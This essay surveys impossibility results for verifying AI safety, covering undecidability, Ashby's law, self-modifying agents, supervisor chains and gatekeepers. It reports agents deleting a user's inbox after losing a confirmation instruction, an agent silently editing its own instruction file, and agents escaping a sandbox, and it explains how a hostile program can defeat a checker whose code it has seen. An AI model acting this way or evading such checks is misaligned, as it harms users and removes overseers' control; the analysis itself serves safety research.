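Hasan's conclusion doesn't follow, because the theory can't prove K(x) > n, but a safety policy doesn't require that proof. If the policy is that a car must stay below 50 kilometres an hour, a computer can check a log of a million speeds one by one, however random they are. A verifier can certify every compliant case for any policy that can be checked by calculation in this way. Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance, but a fixed verifier would have to check those proofs, so if Hasan's conclusion were right,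 some compliant outputs could never have such a proof.

Pérez-Acle places the result about n-bit rulebooks in Chaitin's tradition because it also relates the length of a set of rules to what can be established from them. But here too, a sound rulebook omits q because q consults the rulebook and does the opposite, not because q is too complex. Even a very short rulebook can approve programs containing any amount of random data, for example by approving every program without an instruction for the forbidden action.

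### Five kinds of impossibility

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of claims about what AI systems, or the people trying to control them, can't do. It sorts the claims into five kinds by what causes the impossibility.

| Kind | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite rules can't settle infinitely many cases | The halting problem |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many different theories | No learning method is best for every problem |
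| Indistinguishability | The data don't preserve the difference between two explanations | Behaviour alone can't separate people's preferences from their mistakes in pursuing them |
| Trade-offs | Several desirable things conflict | No voting system has every property that people want |
| Intractability | An answer exists, but finding it takes too much time or memory | Working out ethical rules from the interactions of many agents |

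They classify the halting problem, Rice's theorem, Chaitin's theorem and the result of Alfonseca and colleagues under deduction. Pérez-Acle's results on rulebooks also belong there. Young's theorem about ambiguous rules is a case of intractability, as is Pérez-Acle's result that a time limit makes checking possible but slow. Kosoy's example of an agent that can't know which of two actions is a trap fits best under induction. More data can help with a problem of induction, and a faster computer can help with one of intractability, but neither can make an undecidable question decidable.

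The results on deduction rule out a method that works for every program, but the proof about the thermostat is still a certain guarantee within its assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion that these results "deny 100%-guarantees for security" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Accepting less certainty doesn't make a general method possible. Pérez-Acle points out that no checker that tosses coins can be right about every program with a probability of at least two thirds. If one existed, an ordinary algorithm could work through the possible coin tosses until one answer accounted for more than half of the probability, and that answer would always be correct.

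### What the theorems prove

The established result applies to any programming language that can express every computation, with no limit on time or memory, and whose programs can perform some forbidden action. A program is safe if it never performs that action. Any sound checker, meaning one that approves only safe programs, fails to approve infinitely many safe programs, no matter how much time it has or which AI system helps it.

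Real computers have limited memory, so for any one computer the question is decidable in principle. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this doesn't restore a general guarantee, citing a theorem that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem shows that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that holds in all finite structures. A checker can therefore examine one finite machine completely, given enough time, but no checker can confirm every true claim about all finite machines.

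Several stronger conclusions don't follow:

- That some safe programs are beyond every sound procedure. For any safe program, there is a sound procedure that approves that program and nothing else. The difficulty is in knowing that the procedure is sound.
- That dangerous programs will get past a sound checker. It never approves one, so the cost falls on safe programs that it rejects or keeps waiting.
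- That most safe programs are hard to check. The theorems don't say how common the difficult ones are, and in Pérez-Acle's simulations they were rare among random programs.
- That people must predict harm in order to prevent it. A guard could let HaltHarm run for as long as it liked and block only the call to HarmHumans().
- That a useful or superintelligent AI system must be one of the programs that a checker misses. Alfonseca and colleagues think that restricting programs enough to verify them would make them useless for the hardest problems, which published replies dispute.

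## The case that open-ended agents outgrow any fixed guarantee

The halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program, but people need guarantees only for the agents they want to build. Several writers argue that even these guarantees are impossible if the agents are open-ended. Their arguments start from the observation that such agents deliberate, adapt to a changing world, and may one day maintain themselves and rewrite their own code.

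### Knowing an agent's values

Some researchers hope that good values will make it unnecessary to predict what an AI system will do. People can't foresee AlphaGo's next move, but they can expect it to help AlphaGo win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reply that finding out an agent's values already requires predicting its behaviour. They consider three views of what those values are:

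- Values may summarise behaviour. Rabbits like carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. On this view, knowing that an agent doesn't want to hurt people means already knowing that it tends not to.
- Values may be something the agent picked up in training. A robot that learned to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like red floors instead, and given some red paint, it might start painting the ground. To find out which it learned, someone has to predict what it would do with the paint.
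- Designers may build values in directly. Knowing them would then be enough, but the systems that seem most likely to lead to general intelligence have no such built-in values.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask only for a prediction of whether an agent's results will be acceptable, not of its every action. They suspect that even this may be impossible, because a general agent can run any computation, including one like HaltHarm, which does harm only if some arbitrary machine halts. A language model with external memory, for example, can simulate any Turing machine.

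They acknowledge that the same reasoning applies to calculators. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable ones. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter version of the essay, puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show at least that their system won't use arbitrary Turing machines.

Some guarantees don't depend on what the agent computes. The proof that programs running on the seL4 kernel can't interfere with one another holds whatever those programs compute. A cap on an agent's spending works the same way. The argument has much more force against attempts to prove that an agent has good values, because such a proof would have to account for what the agent computes.

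Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a second argument that doesn't use the halting problem. They assume that an agent can't be certain how its deliberation will turn out until it has weighed the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict with certainty whether an agent would act safely, an intelligent agent could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. That contradicts the assumption, so no such procedure exists.

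But an agent can be certain of something about its decision without knowing the decision. A chess program that chooses from a list of legal moves will play a legal move, however long it searches, and knowing this doesn't help to choose the move. A guarantee needs only this kind of knowledge. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that their argument doesn't rule out confident predictions that fall short of certainty, such as a person's prediction that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They want any such prediction to have a proven margin of error, and know of no reliable way to provide one for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

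One commenter on the shorter essay found this unsurprising, because most alignment researchers had long ago given up on proving a superintelligence safe. Kuhn replied that people should still become more pessimistic about alignment once they realise it depends on prediction.

### Assurance of the kind people have about each other

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) thinks the best anyone can achieve is an agent whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. This is about what we expect from well-behaved people and trained animals. The name is modelled on "bounded rationality", the idea that real decision-makers settle for good-enough choices.

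Minai argues that a generally intelligent agent is a complex adaptive system, whose behaviour emerges from many interacting parts and changes with experience. The world it acts in is also complex, and its actions change that world. Nobody can list the situations it will meet, and its values may shift as it learns, so any "factory settings" for good behaviour may not last. Minai also sees a trade-off between attributes that make an agent safe, such as obedience and transparency, and those that make it useful, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. Even a robot waiter would need all the useful attributes to cope with a real restaurant, and they would also allow it to deceive and disobey.

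An agent's behavior can be bounded even when it is too complex to forecast in detail. A double pendulum can move chaotically, yet its tip never gets further from the pivot than the combined length of its two arms. Similarly, a robot waiter with weak motors can't crush a customer's hand, whatever it has learned. Minai allows for such bounds, suggesting that agents could have unchangeable built-in features that limit misalignment before it becomes dangerous. But Minai also expects millions or billions of agents to roam the physical world and the internet without constant supervision, and considers kill switches futile for them. This forecast depends on people choosing to use agents this way.

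If the forecast is right, "almost always acceptable" is weak assurance. If a billion agents each make 1,000 decisions a day and one decision in a million is unacceptable, they will make a million unacceptable decisions a day. People also make mistakes, but mostly different ones at different times, whereas a billion copies of an agent may share the same flaw.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

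The idea that a controller has to be as complex as what it controls comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Its best-known statement is a law that Ross Ashby published in 1956. Suppose that a system can suffer 64 different disturbances, that its controller has eight possible responses, and that giving the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. The controller must then give the same response to at least eight disturbances, so there are at least eight possible outcomes. To hold the outcome constant, it would need 64 responses.

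*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula,

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V is variety, which we can measure as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. E stands for the variables the controller should protect, D for the disturbances and R for the controller's responses. K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without action by the controller, as a thick wall does. In the example, V(D) is 6, V(R) is 3 and K is 0, so V(E) is at least 3, which means at least eight outcomes.

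A fixed controller has to counter only the disturbances that affect the protected variable. An open-ended agent therefore does not necessarily defeat it, even though the agent keeps producing new behaviour and V(D) keeps growing while V(R) stays the same. A thermostat has only two responses but copes with endless varieties of weather, because weather affects the room only by warming or cooling it. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* also covers how people regulate systems that are too large for anyone to know completely.

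The law's assumption about responses can also fail. Refusing a payment has the same result regardless of its recipient or purpose, so a framework that can only pay or refuse can enforce a spending cap against an unlimited variety of plans without distinguishing between them. A controller that had to approve every honest purchase and refuse every fraud would need to tell them apart, even as the agent invented new frauds. The law therefore does little to limit containment, but it is a real obstacle to guaranteeing that an agent's work is good.

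In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby connects the law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove. If a supervisor can send an agent 10 bits a second, and describing the agent's mistakes takes 20 bits a second, some mistakes will go uncorrected, though one bit is enough to tell the agent to stop.

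Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on a related result, the good regulator theorem, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They infer that anything able to control an advanced AI system would be about as complex as the system, and might itself need to be controlled. But a model in the theorem's sense can leave out almost everything about the system. A thermostat's model of a room, for example, only has to represent whether the room is too cold.

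### Machinery that maintains itself

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up many of Landry's arguments, apply similar reasoning to a future in which learning machinery runs its own mines and factories and replaces its own parts. To stay harmless, the machinery would have to detect its effects on the world, model them, compare them with its goals and correct any errors. They argue that every step misses something. Tracking all the physical effects of one component takes many components, each with its own effects, so adding hardware makes the problem worse.

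Some components will have uncontrolled effects that happen to help them last longer or get copied, and those components will become more common, much as in natural selection. Hardware tolerates a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, and making it requires conditions that would kill us. Landry and Ellen conclude that the machinery would gradually change the planet toward conditions that suit hardware, until people could no longer survive there. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

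The reply to Ashby's law applies here too. A controller only has to track effects that reach something people need. A thermometer measures air temperature regardless of which of a trillion components released the heat. Landry and Ellen call this example misleading because the machinery couldn't control countless other conditions that matter. They have a point, since nobody can set a limit on a pollutant that nobody has thought to measure. But the existence of uncontrolled effects doesn't show that they will accumulate until they kill everyone.

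Landry and Ellen's argument needs selection to be stronger than control, and selection requires variants that get copied. Exact copying removes most accidental variants. If every copy of a program has to match a 256-bit checksum, a random error goes undetected only about once in 10⁷⁷ times. Landry and Ellen reply that error correction at one level doesn't catch errors at a higher level. A perfect copy of a program can still do harm when it interacts with other programs, and learning machinery also changes its own programs by design.

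A critic of the argument suggested that an aligned system would foresee this danger and design a successor to avoid it. Ellen answered that the critic was assuming the ability to control outcomes, which is what is in dispute. Neither side has a proof. To show that control must fail, Landry and Ellen would need to work out how fast harmful variants spread and how fast the machinery could find and remove them. The argument is still a good reason to distrust any guarantee meant to last for centuries over machinery that is free to redesign itself.

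### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, do offer a proof. They define their three terms as follows:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe, whether because of a proof, tests or both.
- A system is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

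They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version of the proof, an AI system A judges whether programs always stop, and A itself always answers in a finite time. A program G runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. A safe system can't answer that G always stops, because that answer would be false, so G does stop. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

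G closely resembles the program that Pérez-Acle uses to show that every sound rulebook leaves out at least one safe program. A better system would likewise have a new version of G.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result in two ways. First, they add a time limit of T steps. There is then a program for which people who trust the system can prove, in a few lines, that it won't stop within the limit. The system itself must work for almost T steps before it can safely give the same answer. Second, they consider systems that give probabilities, with an allowed error of up to 0.25. If such a system always finishes, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, but the system never gives an answer about it.

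How much this matters depends on the definitions. The human in the proof solves the problem by assuming that A is safe, not by seeing anything that A misses. A second AI system that trusts A could solve it just as easily. A could also truthfully state that G stops if A never makes false claims, but the task doesn't allow that answer.

People can be in A's position too. Suppose a program runs forever if Ann certifies by noon that it will stop, and otherwise stops at noon. If Ann never makes mistakes, the program will stop, and her colleagues can certify this by noon, but she can't. By this definition, a perfectly reliable person whom everyone trusts would lack general intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they accept that a safe, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. If general intelligence means doing as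 well as people on nearly all the problems they care about, the theorem doesn't rule out a safe, trusted system having it.

"Safe" also has an unusual meaning here, which is that the system makes no false claims. A system that answers "don't know" to everything is safe, and so is one that correctly explains how to make a nerve agent. The theorem shows that a system can still keep this guarantee, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. The known examples of such questions are all puzzles about the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that these puzzles may become less artificial as general-purpose systems spread and other programs call on them.

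### Agents that rewrite their own code

Gumbau Mezquita argues more directly that guarantees can't keep up with an agent that improves itself. Even if someone checks the finite machine the agent runs on now, the next version may be larger, so a lasting guarantee has to cover machines of every size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for proving such guarantees.

Many statements about machines of every size nevertheless have short proofs. For example, we can prove that an agent's recorded spending never exceeds 1,000 euros by showing that each step respects the limit, whatever the machine's size. Gumbau Mezquita also points out that checking even one finite system can be infeasible, as with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. The number of positions makes it very hard to prove that a program plays perfectly, but it doesn't prevent us from proving that the program plays only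 legal moves.

The main theorem concerns agents that change themselves. An update rule Φ turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that does nothing counts as unsafe both before and after the update. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its status under Φ depends only on its behaviour.

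Gumbau Mezquita goes further with the "Safety-Generality Dichotomy", concluding that no algorithm can determine whether a program known to be safe now will still be safe after its next update, unless its behaviour has stopped changing. Only narrow AI systems could then have a lasting safety certificate.

This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the difficulty may lie entirely in finding out whether the original program is safe, as it does in the paper's own example. There, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update produces a program that answers at most one input, the number 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

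No algorithm can decide, for every safe program and every update, whether the updated program is still safe. A safe program can contain the code of some machine M without running it, and an update can make the program run M and then perform a forbidden action. The updated program is safe exactly when M never stops, so deciding whether it is safe would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do for every machine. This doesn't rule out a proof that a particular agent stays safe under a particular way of updating it.

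Such a proof doesn't require the agent to stop changing. If an agent may rewrite anything except the code that checks its payments, it can keep inventing new behaviour forever without breaking its spending limit. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted updates, but counts this as giving up some capacity for self-improvement. In the paper, a system is fully general only if it can modify itself without restriction. This standard would exclude people too, because they can't rewrite their own brains at will.

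Another definition limits the theorem in the opposite direction, to update rules that always turn two programs with identical behavior into successors with identical behavior. Real updates change a program's code or a network's weights, and two networks with the same outputs can change in different ways when developers train them on the same new example.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers using one AI system to supervise another. A supervisor weaker than the agent will have blind spots, while an equally capable one needs its own supervisor, which leads to an endless chain of supervisors. The proof about blind spots concerns supervisors that judge a program by its outputs on a finite set of inputs. A program can behave well on all of those inputs and badly on others, which is a good argument against relying on tests. But a supervisor that can read the program isn't limited in this way. For example,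 if a program outputs n + n for any whole number n, we can tell from the code that the result is always even, without trying every n.

Reading the program also allows the chain of supervisors to end. If the agent has to supply a proof with each update, the last supervisor can be a proof checker a few hundred lines long, which is far less capable than the agent and never modifies itself. The agent must wait for the checker to finish, or the new version will run uncertified until then. Some safe updates will never be approved because nobody finds a proof for them.

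### Steering an open-ended search

Researchers who want to build open-ended systems also worry about control. Hughes and colleagues call solutions to the safety problems "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, because the solutions may depend on how the system works.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) attributes the difficulty to designers' indirect influence on the results. In ordinary machine learning, a designer can get an accurate classifier by rewarding accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that might lead to something valuable, more like a regulator of an economy than a designer of a product. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception. Agents produced by an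 open-ended search may likewise have goals that differ both from what the search rewarded and from what its designers wanted.

Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in this gap. They argue that much of what people value, including justice and intellectual life, exists because humans went beyond what evolution rewarded. They therefore disagree with researchers who want to tie an agent as closely as possible to a chosen objective.

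Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes. Breeders made foxes tame within about 30 generations without understanding or controlling most of what went on in the animals. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads did great damage without affecting the pest. The researchers propose measuring predictability directly by running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and seeing how far the copies drift apart. They also propose a benchmark in which a search must find as many new robot behaviours as it can without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. This task combines endless novelty with a fixed limit, but they offer no method that is guaranteed to succeed at it.

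*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety certificates for open-ended systems expire. The paper defines R_t(A) as the harm an observer expects from a future artefact A, given what they know at time t. Certification fails if R_t(A) is at or below an acceptable level ε but R_t(B), for a later artefact B, is above it.

This definition misses the most worrying case, an artefact that seems harmless at time t but turns out to be harmful. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so if B meets the definition, the observer already expects it to be too harmful and can refuse to certify it. Novelty also doesn't imply harm. A program that composes ever stranger music could be open-ended without hurting anyone, and Sheth and colleagues themselves note that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that an agent will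 become misaligned.

Their examples are more persuasive than the formula. An agent running on OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, had instructions to ask before acting on a user's email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that condensed it dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file guiding its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

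Both failures support the case for limits outside the agent. A framework that required confirmation for every deletion would have kept requiring it whatever the model forgot, and one that gave the agent no way to edit its instruction file would have prevented the second failure. Neither rule depends on predicting what the agent will do next. An agent's views could still drift in other ways, such as through what it reads and remembers.

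Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. As evidence they cite the growth of OpenClaw, which within 60 days of its launch reportedly had more than 300,000 users and a registry of over 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that safety work can fall behind fast growth, but it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A faster proof checker, for instance, would let an agent try new designs more quickly with no loss of safety.

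One of their proposed remedies is to keep exploration within a small distance of behaviour known to be safe. Suppose each design has 100 yes-or-no features, and the agent may change at most three features of a trusted design. It can then produce only 166,751 designs, including the original, so it eventually runs out of new ones. If each new design becomes the starting point for the next, the agent can keep going, but it can reverse all 100 features in 34 steps. The original design's safety record then doesn't guarantee that the new design is safe, so each new starting point needs its own certificate.

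## Must a guarantee cover every possible program?

When Alfonseca and colleagues' paper appeared in a journal in 2021, much of the press took it to mean that nobody could ever make a complex AI system safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disputes that reading. It accepts the theorem, but points out that the theorem concerns a method for judging arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, although no algorithm can recognise every harmless program.

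Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program as a subroutine. CSER replies that engineers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary. It also replies that being able to run any program doesn't make a system unpredictable. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation, but people have reasons for the computations they choose. Only the first reply could support a guarantee, since nobody has proved limits on what people will choose to do. CSER concedes that AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk.

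Someone still has to show that a given system is predictable. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* gives that responsibility to the builder, and leaves open whether a system can be flexible enough to be generally intelligent and still constrained enough to predict.

It is fair to put the burden there, as we do with bridges and aircraft. But the essay's test is stricter than necessary. It requires showing that the system won't use arbitrary Turing machines, while guarantees like seL4's hold whatever the programs compute. A builder only has to prove the property people need, and can leave the rest of the system's behaviour unpredictable.

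Researchers have proposed several ways to restrict the question so that a builder can answer it, and each has a price.

### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI system has a desired property. They conclude that developers should build safety in from the start. Developers would begin with a finite set of models and operations that provably have the property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems, each proven to have the property.

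Their main requirement is that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input. If the input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and test each output with a "judge", a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for its input. This makes it decidable whether every output is acceptable, but the check may take far too long. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible images. A faster method is to work through regions of inputs where the network behaves linearly.

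Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs instead. The judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed acceptable answer. The result always passes the judge's check, whatever the network computes. Filtering requires more computation and produces some useless answers, but the main difficulty is writing the judge.

Agents can break this guarantee because they run in loops. A language model may never produce the marker that ends its text, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop that may have no such limit, and the judge has approved only single outputs. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that eventually forces the whole agent into a final state. They want this limit to make checking practical, so that it takes something like 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps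 would take two weeks.

They also suggest giving the agent the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising with time until it exceeds every possible reward. This is meant to avoid the fate of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom went on fetching water after the house had flooded. A counter outside the agent's control does guarantee that the agent stops. The rising cost guarantees it only if someone also proves that the agent really maximises this function.

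Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable, though they stress that halting doesn't make it aligned. The claim is true only if the inputs are also limited. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample. For any machine M, there is a program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops. But it outputs 0 for every n exactly when M never stops, so no algorithm can decide, for every M, whether the program always outputs 0. An agent that finishes every task but accepts tasks of any length can therefore pose the same problem as one that runs forever.

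Gumbau Mezquita directs the two objections about finite machines at Melo and colleagues in particular: checking even one machine can be infeasible, and no method covers them all. The first objection is more serious, because a builder can demand a new proof for each new version of an agent.

### A fixed number of steps

A builder can also limit the question to an agent's next H steps. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this idea to corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. Nayebi first considers an agent that an attacker has altered. By the usual reduction from the halting problem, no algorithm can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi extends this result to checkers that can consult a "scalable oversight" scheme, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems,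 if the agents can consult it too.

Nayebi claims that a randomised checker can decide quickly (in polynomial time), with only a small chance of error, whether an agent is safe over a fixed horizon of H steps. An agent counts as safe if the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. The check would reveal only whether the agent is safe, so a company could keep its model and its users' data private.

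The proof doesn't establish this. Its checker runs the agent repeatedly, adds random noise to each result to protect privacy, and classifies the agent as safe if the average falls below one quarter. An agent that commits a violation in 10% of its runs would usually pass. With enough runs, the test can distinguish agents that never commit violations from those that do so at least half the time, but it provides little information about agents in between.

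A better test is unlikely to rescue the claim. Suppose an agent guesses a solution to a logic puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. The probability of a violation is then exactly zero only if the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to test whether the probability is exactly zero would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT, the hard problem behind Young's theorem about ambiguous rules. Most computer scientists doubt that even a randomised method can solve 3-SAT quickly.

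A fixed horizon makes it possible to estimate the risk. If an agent completes three million independent runs without a violation, we can be 95% confident that the risk per run is below one in a million. If neither the agent nor its surroundings involve chance, a single run of H steps shows whether a violation occurs within those steps from that starting point. But neither result applies beyond step H. Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens, as in current safety tests, and an agent that works for days will far exceed that.

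### A time budget

A gatekeeper can enforce the horizon by stopping every program after T steps. To find out whether a program performs a forbidden action in that time, it can run the program in a sandbox for T steps. Could a checker save time by reading the code instead?

Pérez-Acle proves that a guarantee can't always cover every possible program. Suppose a checker D is right about every program. We can then write a program d that runs D on d's own code with budget T. If D answers "permitted", d performs the forbidden action, and if D answers "forbidden", d does nothing. Either way, D's answer is wrong if D finishes early enough for d to act within the budget. So D has to work on d for about T steps, up to a constant factor that depends on how efficiently one program can run another. Even for a very large budget, d can be short, because its length grows only with the number of digits in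 T.

A checker that is always right therefore can't be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program in the sandbox. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, gives each program a computation budget instead of checking it in advance. Each transaction pays for its computation in "gas" and stops if the gas runs out.

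The same theorem shows why the finite memory of real computers is little help. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no outside input and hasn't performed the forbidden action after 2ᵐ steps, it is repeating itself and will never perform it. But with just 64 bits, enough for eight characters of text, this check could take 2⁶⁴ steps, or about 585 years at a billion steps a second. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right about such programs needs at least roughly as much memory as they have.

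### Treating the world as a finite game

The "finite game" argument, which appeared in 2026, applies similar reasoning to the physical world. A superintelligent agent would act very slowly, perhaps once a month. Before each action took effect, a weaker but vastly faster AI system would work through every way it could lead to a catastrophe, and veto it if necessary. The argument makes eight assumptions:

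- A finite region of space with finite energy has a finite number of distinguishable states, as a result in physics called the Bekenstein bound implies.
- Every goal the agent could have has a finite description.
- The overseer can carry out any computation, given enough time.
- Known physics covers everything that could matter in a catastrophe.
- The overseer controls the agent's connection to the world.
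- The overseer is fast enough to examine all the relevant possibilities between actions, and there is time to intervene physically.
- The overseer can recognise catastrophic outcomes.
- The overseer is itself roughly aligned with human interests.

The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption about speed, although the author expects people to disagree most about whether known physics is complete enough. The Bekenstein bound makes the number of possibilities finite, but the author accepts that no computer could go through all the possible states of the Earth. The author therefore proposes grouping those states into a few categories, such as "all humans are dead" and "not all humans are dead". Sorting things into a few categories can still be hard, however. The halting problem has only two categories, programs that halt and programs that don't, and no algorithm can sort every program correctly.

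If the agent outputs one bit at a time, the author's own figure of 10¹⁸ operations per bit lets the overseer examine every continuation for about 60 bits, or less than eight characters of text. A message of 2,000 characters has 16,000 bits and about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ possible versions. No realistic advantage in speed would let the overseer examine them all. It could instead try to understand what the agent was writing, but then the guarantee would depend on the overseer's judgement, and the agent's greater intelligence would matter again.

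### A list of programs that may run

A gatekeeper can avoid most of these difficulties by not trying to judge every program. Pérez-Acle describes what it needs as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

P is the set of programs that comply with the rule, O is the set that the gatekeeper must admit, and A is the set that it does admit. A must include every program in O and none outside P, but may omit any other program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can exist exactly when some decidable A satisfies this condition. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable A is enough. The proof is simple, because a procedure for recognising the programs in A is itself a gatekeeper, and any gatekeeper provides such a procedure.

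How hard this is depends on O. If O contains every safe program, the task is still impossible. If O contains only programs that load a number and return it, as in Pérez-Acle's example, a simple check of the code is enough. But making some safe programs optional doesn't always help. Suppose users can label any program "required" or "optional", and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program labelled "required". It can ignore the optional ones, but it still needs a method that recognises every safe program, because any of them could be labelled "required".

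Working systems already use such lists. The Linux kernel checks small extension programs, called eBPF programs, and loads only those it can prove safe. A system that uses proof-carrying code accepts any program that comes with a valid proof.

The gatekeeper also turns away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many, using millions of machines small enough to classify exactly. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", the simplest list admits only machines that don't contain the action. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of machines that never publish anything admitted 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Better lists would admit more, but these results show that a simple list can become less useful as programs grow.

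Other restrictions limit the agent in different ways. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a monitor with a simple language rules out decisions that the language can't express, requiring proofs rules out safe actions whose proofs are too long, and a short planning horizon prevents the agent from considering long-term consequences.

### Random programs and hostile ones

The theorems prove that difficult programs exist, but not how often a gatekeeper would encounter them. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine that can count, jump between instructions, publish numbers and perform a forbidden action. A test ran each program for a set number of steps and approved it if it hadn't performed the forbidden action by then. Pérez-Acle checked the test's results only for programs whose true status was certain,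 for example because they had stopped or returned to an earlier state.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and short tests caught most of those. Among programs with 24 instructions, 8-step tests missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, 16-step tests missed 2.9%, and 32-step tests missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, 64-step tests missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

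Longer tests didn't remove every error for confidentiality. At every horizon from 64 steps to the maximum of 4,096, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at the longer horizons and found that every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

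Hostile programs gave very different results. Pérez-Acle wrote a version of d against each of eight checkers, with eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran d for the whole budget was right every time, and the other seven were always wrong. Those seven included one that ran d for half the budget, one that searched d's code for the forbidden instruction, and one that tossed a coin. Each hostile program was only a few hundred characters long.

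A capable agent doesn't closely resemble either group, but for tests that can make mistakes, the hostile programs are the better guide. CSER observes that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Ordinary programmers are therefore unlikely to write one by accident, but an agent that can write software and has seen the checker's code could easily write d. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 had found and combined several unknown flaws, which is very different from what a random program does.

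Selection can cause a similar problem without any hostile intent. In the simulation, an 8-step test reduces the share of the longest programs that are unsafe from roughly 1.6% to 0.5%. But all the remaining unsafe programs do nothing unsafe until after step 8. Developers who keep whatever passes their tests may likewise end up with the failures those tests are worst at finding.

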